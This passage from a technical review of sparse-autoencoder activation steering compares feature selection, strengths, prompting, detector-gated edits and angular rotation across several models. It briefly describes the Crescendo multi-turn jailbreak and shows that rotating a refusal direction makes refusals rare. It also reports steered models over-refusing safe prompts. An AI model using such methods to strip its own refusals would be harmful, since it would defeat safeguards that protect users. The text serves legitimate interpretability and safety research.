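The first, stability, describes whether an edit changes the predictions in the same way in every context. Let Δᵢ be the change in all next-token scores in context i, and Δ̄ the average of these changes. Stability is the average of

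|cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

over the contexts. A value of 1 means that the edit always changes the scores along the same line, and a value near zero means that its effect depends almost entirely on the context.

The second measure, collateral spread, counts how many features of a second SAE, at a later layer, change their activation by more than 0.05. Duan divides this count by the length of Δᵢ, averaged over the contexts, so that a feature doesn't look worse just because it has a larger effect. If an edit moves 12 later features and changes the token scores by a length of 4, its spread is 3.

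The predictors describe the feature's encoder and decoder directions, how often and how strongly it is active, which features are active alongside it, and how its direction would directly affect the token scores. One predictor, crowding, is the average overlap between a decoder direction and its nearest neighbours. Duan combined the predictors in a linear model and tested it on features not used to fit it. When activation strength was left out, the linear model's predictions of how many later features would move had a rank correlation with the measured values of 0.38 in Gemma and 0.56 to 0.63 in the other three language models.

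The best predictor of how many later features an edit moved was crowding in GPT-2 and the size of the direct effect on the token scores in Pythia and Llama. In Llama, the length of the decoder direction correlated at 0.73 with the size of an edit's effect. Decoder directions vary in length in the Llama SAE but not in the other three, so the same coefficient moves the activations farther for some Llama features than for others, which accounts for some of the difference in their effects.

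Duan then used the linear model to rank features it had not been trained on. Duan steered on new text with the features predicted to be clean and those predicted to be messy, using 25 to 32 features in each group. The table shows the main selection method for each model.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 | Both |
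| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 | Stability only |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450 | Spread only |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281 | Spread only |

The selection worked best in GPT-2, although the difference in spread there was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had 26% less spread, and the two groups had almost equal effects overall. In Gemma, the difference in spread was only 4%, and the features predicted to be clean were, if anything, less stable.

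These results don't predict the strength at which a benchmark score will start to fall. Duan measured no benchmarks, and the comparison of the four models used a single coefficient of 1.0. The edits were also very weak, with an average KL divergence on the new text of about 0.007 in Pythia and 0.001 in Gemma. Swapping two close answers in the earlier example gave 0.02, so edits this weak would rarely change an answer on a multiple-choice test. The results cover only the range where scores would barely change, and a feature that seems to do little harm there could still have a low threshold.

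In a follow-up in GPT-2, Duan steered the same groups at coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2. The clean features remained more stable at all three, but their advantage in spread was no longer significant at 2, so selecting clean features may help less at higher strengths.

### Model size and target behaviour

Sprejer and colleagues measured accuracy directly, but with edits that combine several features. Their method, Auto Steer, generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and optimises an activation value for each feature. They requested 14 behaviours, such as humour, empathy and conciseness, while the model answered MMLU questions with written-out reasoning.

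| Model | No steering | Behaviour requested in the prompt | Auto Steer | Retention under Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 80% |

The 70B model lost a much smaller share of its ability than the 8B model, even though Auto Steer changed its behaviour almost as much. On a five-point scale, the behaviour rating rose by 0.48 in the 70B model and 0.56 in the 8B model. Prompting barely reduced accuracy, but it also changed the behaviour rating less, by 0.02 in the 70B model and 0.20 in the 8B model. If prompting and Auto Steer were compared at settings that changed behaviour equally, the accuracy gap between them would probably be narrower.

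The averages hide large differences between behaviours. The following scores are all for Auto Steer in the 8B model.

| Requested behaviour | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Persuasive | 61.4% |
| Concise | 60.8% |
| Diplomatic | 60.8% |
| Emotional | 33.3% |
| Humorous | 32.2% |
| Educational | 24.7% |

Each score has a standard error of less than four points, so chance can't explain a spread of 37 points. With the edit for an educational style, the model did no better than guessing. The order was different in the 70B model, which scored 62.0% with the educational edit but only 36.3% with the motivational one. So a larger model does not guarantee a small loss for every behaviour.

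Sprejer and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when the model was steered towards emotional and creative behaviours, which were almost absent from its normal answers to exam questions. Unsteered answers scored 4.9 out of 5 for professionalism but only 1.0 for humour, so the humour edit had much more to change. The behaviours themselves seem compatible with correct answers, because prompting for them did not lower average accuracy. Adding the prompt to Auto Steer raised the score for the educational style from 24.7% to 50.9%.

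The differences could also come from the size of the edits. Auto Steer chooses the features and their values itself, so the edits for humour and conciseness may differ in both strength and the number of features changed. Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength and did not vary the number of features, so each score covers only one setting. A weaker humour edit might do little harm.

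The effect of model size is uncertain for the same reason. The two Llama models come from different releases, and a default edit may be stronger in one than in the other, relative to the length of the residual stream. Sprejer and colleagues suggest that the default settings could explain why the smaller model's performance fell more. Testing this would require comparing the models using edits that are the same share of the residual stream's length or that produce the same change in behaviour.

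### Layer

The layer matters partly because it determines what an edit can still influence. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and features in the layers between had low scores of both kinds.

Arad and colleagues measured steering success by counting how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in generated texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all layers. It rose to about 0.8 for the later layers alone, and to between 1.1 and 1.4 for features with an output score above 0.9, so the choice of feature mattered even within the later layers. Later layers did not always give better results, though. In the AXBENCH results, layer 31 scored higher than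 layer 20 without feature selection but lower with it.

An early-layer feature with little direct effect on the output may need a stronger edit to change the target behaviour, and that stronger edit would do more harm. This is plausible but untested, since these experiments did not measure benchmark accuracy at different layers.

### Dictionary width

The number of features in an SAE is also called its dictionary width. Duan's experiment in Llama-3.1-8B partly tests the suggestion that larger SAEs allow more precise edits. It compared SAEs of about 32,000 features with SAEs of about 128,000, using the same model, layers, texts and coefficient.

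The wider dictionary was not clearly better. For features predicted to be clean, average stability was higher with the wide dictionary than with the narrow one (0.260 versus 0.220), but so was collateral spread (0.248 versus 0.209). The spread figures are hard to compare because Duan also replaced the SAE used to count changes at the later layer, and the number of features counted depends on how finely that SAE divides the activations.

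Choosing features in advance also became less reliable with the wide dictionary. When Duan used the full set of predictors, the clean and messy groups no longer differed significantly on either main measure. Duan did not measure benchmark scores, so a wider dictionary could still improve those. Anthropic's largest SAE was also far outside the range Duan tested.

### SAE training

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features from the same activations. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried to make training more consistent in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* by adding a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They trained Top-K SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, starting from different random values each time. By their strictest test, the penalty raised the share of working features that reappeared in other runs from fewer than 2% to about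 35%.

They then steered features from two SAEs with 40 active features per token, one trained with the penalty and one without. They added 5 times the feature's decoder direction while the model generated text, and used another language model to judge whether the output had moved toward the feature's concept. The output was judged to have moved toward the concept in 57 of 900 texts (6.3%) without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

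The doubling applies only to features that an automatic labelling tool could explain. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 features from each SAE, and the tool produced valid explanations for all 300 from the ordinary SAE but only 185 from the penalised one. If steering the other 115 had never succeeded, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, which is too close to the ordinary SAE's 6.3% to establish an improvement. The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 working features out of 16,384.

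Jedryszek and Crook attribute the better steering to this pruning, which they think removes redundant directions that would interfere with an edit. However, additive steering uses only one decoder direction, so the SAE's other features play no part in it. Pruning could still help if the surviving directions match the model's own concepts better. Jedryszek and Crook leave to future work a comparison with a small SAE trained without the penalty, which would show whether the smaller dictionary alone is responsible. They also didn't test benchmark accuracy under steering, so it is unknown whether the surviving features do less harm at the same strength.

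## Choosing a strength and limiting where the edit applies

Performance starts to fall at different strengths for different features and models, so a strength that was safe in one experiment is only a starting point for the next. Before looking at any scores, a researcher should decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable. The researcher can then raise the strength in large steps until the output breaks down into repetition or nonsense, and search more finely below that point for the strongest target effect that doesn't exceed the acceptable drop. The search rarely needs to go beyond an edit whose norm matches that of a typical residual stream vector, because at that size normalization already shrinks the original signal considerably.

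### A worked example

Suppose an edit should make a model write more formally. Without the edit, the model scores 70% on a four-option test and 80% on written mathematics. The researcher requires a retention of at least 95% on both, which sets the lowest acceptable scores at 67.75% and 76%. These are invented results, with strength as a share of the residual stream's typical length:

| Strength | Formal answers | Four-option test | Written mathematics | Repetitive or unfinished answers |
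|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| 20% | 30% | 69% | 79% | 0% |
| 25% | 47% | 69% | 77% | 0% |
| 30% | 62% | 68% | 74% | 1% |
| 40% | 75% | 64% | 55% | 6% |
| 80% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 100% |

The output has broken down at 80%, so the search stays below that. The effect is strongest at 40%, but the model loses almost a third of its mathematical ability at that strength. A strength of 30% passes the four-option test but not the mathematics test, so the best acceptable setting is 25%. A researcher who ran only the four-option test would have chosen 30%.

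Sampling error can change the choice. Suppose the mathematics test has 1,000 questions, and the edit at 25% makes 60 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. The loss is 3 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.9, which exceeds the 4-point tolerance. A cautious researcher would either use 20% instead or test on more questions. With 4,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would end at about 3.9 and the edit would just pass. The chosen setting still needs a final test on new prompts.

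In Llama 3.1 8B, this procedure would have led to a weaker edit than the clamp of 2.5 that O'Brien and colleagues highlight. At 2.5, the model kept 79% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and 77% on GSM8K. Among the values they tested, requiring the model to keep at least 90% on both would have led to a clamp of 1.5, and requiring at least 95% would have led to 1.0, with somewhat fewer refusals of unsafe prompts. For an edit like this one, the tolerance should also cover refusals of safe prompts, which rose from 3.1% to 11.9% on WildGuard at 2.5.

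### How steering compares with prompting on AXBENCH

Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each of 500 concepts per layer, but they set no minimum for performance. They gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept at each of 14 steering factors, picked the best factor on five of them and reported the scores on the other five. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

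H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. A good answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores the same as gibberish about the concept. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The formula determines how much loss in instruction-following a gain in the concept can offset, so it replaces a tolerance.

As the factor rose, the instruction score fell steadily for every steering method. In the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, the concept score rose and then fell, so beyond some strength both scores got worse. In the later layer, the concept score mostly kept rising, so stronger edits continued to bring out more of the concept but made the model worse at following instructions.

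The table shows the average overall scores across both Gemma-2 models and both layers.

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Training on examples of the concept produces an edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Training adds a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds one direction that both detects and steers the concept | 0.543 |
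| Difference in means | A dense vector comes from texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE, additive | The edit adds the labelled feature's decoder direction | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with examples | The edit adds the feature that best separates texts with and without the concept | 0.157 |
| SAE, clamped | The edit clamps the labelled feature | 0.088 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six SAE-steered answers scored above zero. The concept labels may be part of the reason, since they came from an automatic pipeline that, according to Wu and colleagues, often describes single tokens and misses more abstract ideas. Arad and colleagues showed that choosing features better raises the score, though it stays well below the score for prompting.

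The choice of factor is also noisy. If one answer in six scores above zero, all five answers at a given factor will score zero about 40% of the time, so the choice for a single concept can depend on one or two lucky answers. This noise probably lowers the final score, since some concepts end up with a poor strength. It doesn't inflate the score, because the final score comes from other instructions. Prompting needs no factor, so this noise doesn't affect it.

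AXBENCH does not test knowledge or mathematics, but O'Brien and colleagues compared steering with prompting on MMLU and GSM8K. For prompting, they gave Phi-3 Mini a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to consider safety before answering. They also tested Crescendo, an attack of up to ten turns that starts with innocent questions and works toward a harmful request.

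| | No change | System prompt | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The edit made the model refuse single unsafe prompts much more often. Against Crescendo, the system prompt protected the model at least as well as either clamp, and it barely lowered benchmark scores.

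### Small clamps that act like large ones

In the AXBENCH experiments with clamping, Wu and colleagues found that small and large clamp values had similar effects, a trend they call odd. Both raised the concept score and lowered the instruction score. The smallest clamp was 0.4 times the feature's maximum activation. Where the feature is absent, this clamp makes the weakest edit in the sweep, so it should have changed the answers least.

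One possible cause is the way the clamp measures the feature's current activation. The formula in the paper multiplies the residual stream vector by the encoder weights but leaves out the offset and the threshold that would set an absent feature to zero. The omission may only be shorthand. If the code also leaves them out, a clamp value close to the raw product would barely change the vector, and values above and below it would push the vector in opposite directions. That could explain why the instruction score fell at both ends, but not why a push away from the concept made the concept more common.

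Until someone finds the cause, it isn't safe to assume that the lowest clamp does the least harm. A sweep of clamps needs the unedited model as its baseline, because even the lowest clamp may be a substantial edit.

### The Eiffel Tower experiment

The AXBENCH scores seem hard to reconcile with the success of Golden Gate Claude. To find out why, Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude's behavior in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. He took the direction of a layer 15 feature, scaled it to length 1, and added it at a range of strengths. The feature's recorded maximum activation was 4.77. He used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to rate the outputs on the same three criteria as AXBENCH.

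Below a coefficient of 5, the answers hardly changed. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the tower, and its fluency and instruction-following fell abruptly, with the threshold at about 7 to 9. At higher coefficients, the mentions disappeared and the output became repetitive, such as an endless row of the letter E. The combined score was best at 8.5. The residual stream's typical length at that layer is about 15, so the best edit was a little over half as long.

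That coefficient is only 1.8 times the feature's maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate feature at ten times its maximum. The same multiple would be about 48 in Llama, where almost any value above 20 produced gibberish. Louapre could not explain the difference. The two experiments used different models and SAEs, so ten times the maximum may have been a relatively smaller edit in Claude than in Llama.

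The usable range of coefficients also depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it did not clearly mention the tower at 8 but did at 11. No single coefficient could work well for both prompts, so the one that is best on average will be too weak for some prompts or too strong for others.

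On 400 prompts that he had not used to choose the coefficient, Louapre measured average ratings of 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The average combined score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unedited model whose system prompt told it always to refer to the tower. The harmonic mean of the three average ratings is 1.00, but the combined score is calculated for each answer before averaging, and an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers had a zero on at least one of the three ratings. An answer scored zero if it was fluent but never mentioned the tower, or if it mentioned the tower in broken text.

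Several changes improved the result:

- Clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 produced more mentions of the tower without lowering the other ratings. In AXBENCH, clamping had done worse than adding.
- Less random sampling and a penalty on repeated tokens made the text more fluent. These settings change how the model selects words and leave the edit as it was, so an unedited model might benefit from them too.
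- An automatic search over the strengths of two features, and then of eight features in four layers, improved the combined score only slightly. Fluency rose, but the model mentioned the tower a little less. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were so noisy.

The published charts show the improved scores as bars without exact values, but Louapre mentions that steering still failed on about 20% of prompts, where failure means that at least one rating was zero. This figure can't refer to the original edit, which failed on at least 56%. If it refers to the improved version, the combined score must lie between 0.8 and 1.6, below the 1.67 from prompting. The experiment covers one concept in one model and rates the quality of answers, so it doesn't show how much the best edit would reduce accuracy on MMLU or GSM8K.

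### Editing only when a detector fires

Conditional editing adds a detector and applies the edit only when the detector fires, so that the model isn't pushed toward refusal when a request is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the prompt classifiers that many deployed systems already have, perhaps applying the edit only to borderline prompts where the classifier is unsure. They also ran an initial study that combined steering with a prompt classifier. An SAE feature can also serve as the detector, as in the conditional clamp of Farrell and colleagues or the refusal clamp of Khoriaty and colleagues.

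If the edit costs D points when it is always on, and the detector fires on a share f of ordinary inputs, the average loss is

average loss = f × D

This assumes that inputs that trigger the detector are no more sensitive to the edit than other inputs. For Phi-3 Mini with the refusal feature clamped at 12, D is 32.8 points on MMLU. The table combines the measured results with two hypothetical detectors.

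| When the edit applies | MMLU | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68.8% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Always | 36.0% | 96.0% | 68.4% |
| Detector catches 90% of unsafe prompts, with 2% false alarms | 68.1% | 92.3% | 7.3% |
| Detector catches 97% of unsafe prompts, with 10% false alarms | 65.5% | 94.9% | 12.3% |

Even the less precise detector avoids 90% of the average damage. But real false-alarm rates vary with the test. A detector trained to find dangerous requests would probably flag a larger share of WildGuard's safe prompts, many of which resemble attacks, than of MMLU's geography questions. Even if the average loss is low, it could be concentrated in a few subjects. On MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, a 2% rate means about 280 false alarms, and most of them might be in virology and medicine.

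The detector determines whether the edit applies but doesn't change its strength. A harmless question that the detector flags gets the full clamp of 12, and the model's expected accuracy on it is 36%, the same as if the edit were always on. These questions may make up most of the edited inputs. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, and the detector flags 90% of unsafe prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 prompts, it flags 90 unsafe ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 96% of the edited prompts are harmless.

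When a detector limits where the edit applies, the average benchmark score is no longer useful for choosing a strength. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, an edit that reduced Phi-3 Mini to guessing on every affected question would lower its MMLU score by only 0.9 points, which is within most tolerances. Researchers should therefore choose the strength with the edit switched on for every question, and measure the detector's false alarms separately. How much damage is acceptable on affected inputs depends on the edit's purpose. Broken answers to bomb-making requests may not matter, but an edit meant to improve medical advice has to produce good answers to medical questions.

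A detector that checks every token has many chances to fire by mistake. If it wrongly fires on 0.1% of tokens, independently, a 200-token question has an 18% chance of at least one unwanted edit, and even one can affect every later token.

### Rotation instead of addition

Additive steering has no natural upper limit, because a larger coefficient always moves the vector further. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, avoid this by rotating the vector within a fixed plane. They tested dense refusal directions computed from 416 harmful and 512 harmless prompts, rather than SAE features.

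The plane has two perpendicular axes of length 1. The first, b₁, is the refusal direction. The second, b₂, captures how that direction varies between layers. If p is the part of the activation vector h that lies in the plane, rotation to an angle θ gives

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The formula replaces p with a vector of the same length at the chosen angle and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. For example, let h be (3, 4, 12), with the first two coordinates in the plane. The part in the plane has length 5, and h has length 13. Rotating to 0° gives (5, 0, 12), and rotating to 180° gives (−5, 0, 12), both of length 13. Adding 10 units along the first axis would instead give (13, 4, 12), which has length of about 18.1.

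A rotation can move the vector by at most twice the length of p, here 10 units. This limits the damage, but also the effect on vectors with only a small component in the plane. Keeping the length fixed may matter less than it seems because, as Vu and Nguyen point out, ordinary addition followed by the model's own normalization already amounts to a rotation of less than 180°. Their method rotates the normalized vector before every attention and feed-forward step, while most SAE experiments edit one layer.

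The possible settings are angles on a circle, which makes it simple to search for a strength. Vu and Nguyen tested every 10° in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Refusals were common on one side of the circle and rare on the opposite side, although the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B.

Vu and Nguyen measured performance at each angle on tinyBenchmarks, which contains 100-question versions of six tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Most models stayed close to their unedited scores at every angle, and some scores were higher. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy on all the tests between 160° and 280°. They suspect that other features share the plane in this small model. With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a loss of a few points could easily go undetected, and the small gains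 may be noise.

The good scores may also be due as much to conditional editing as to rotation. The benchmark tests used an adaptive version of the method, which rotates a vector only if it already points partly toward refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors from harmful prompts tended to point toward refusal, and those from harmless prompts tended to point away from it. The adaptive method may therefore have rotated few vectors on many of the benchmark questions.

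Without the condition, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle, which suggests that rotation alone disrupts larger models fairly little. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B often became incoherent over a wide range of angles and sometimes inserted refusals in other languages. The adaptive version kept the text closer to what the unedited model would write.
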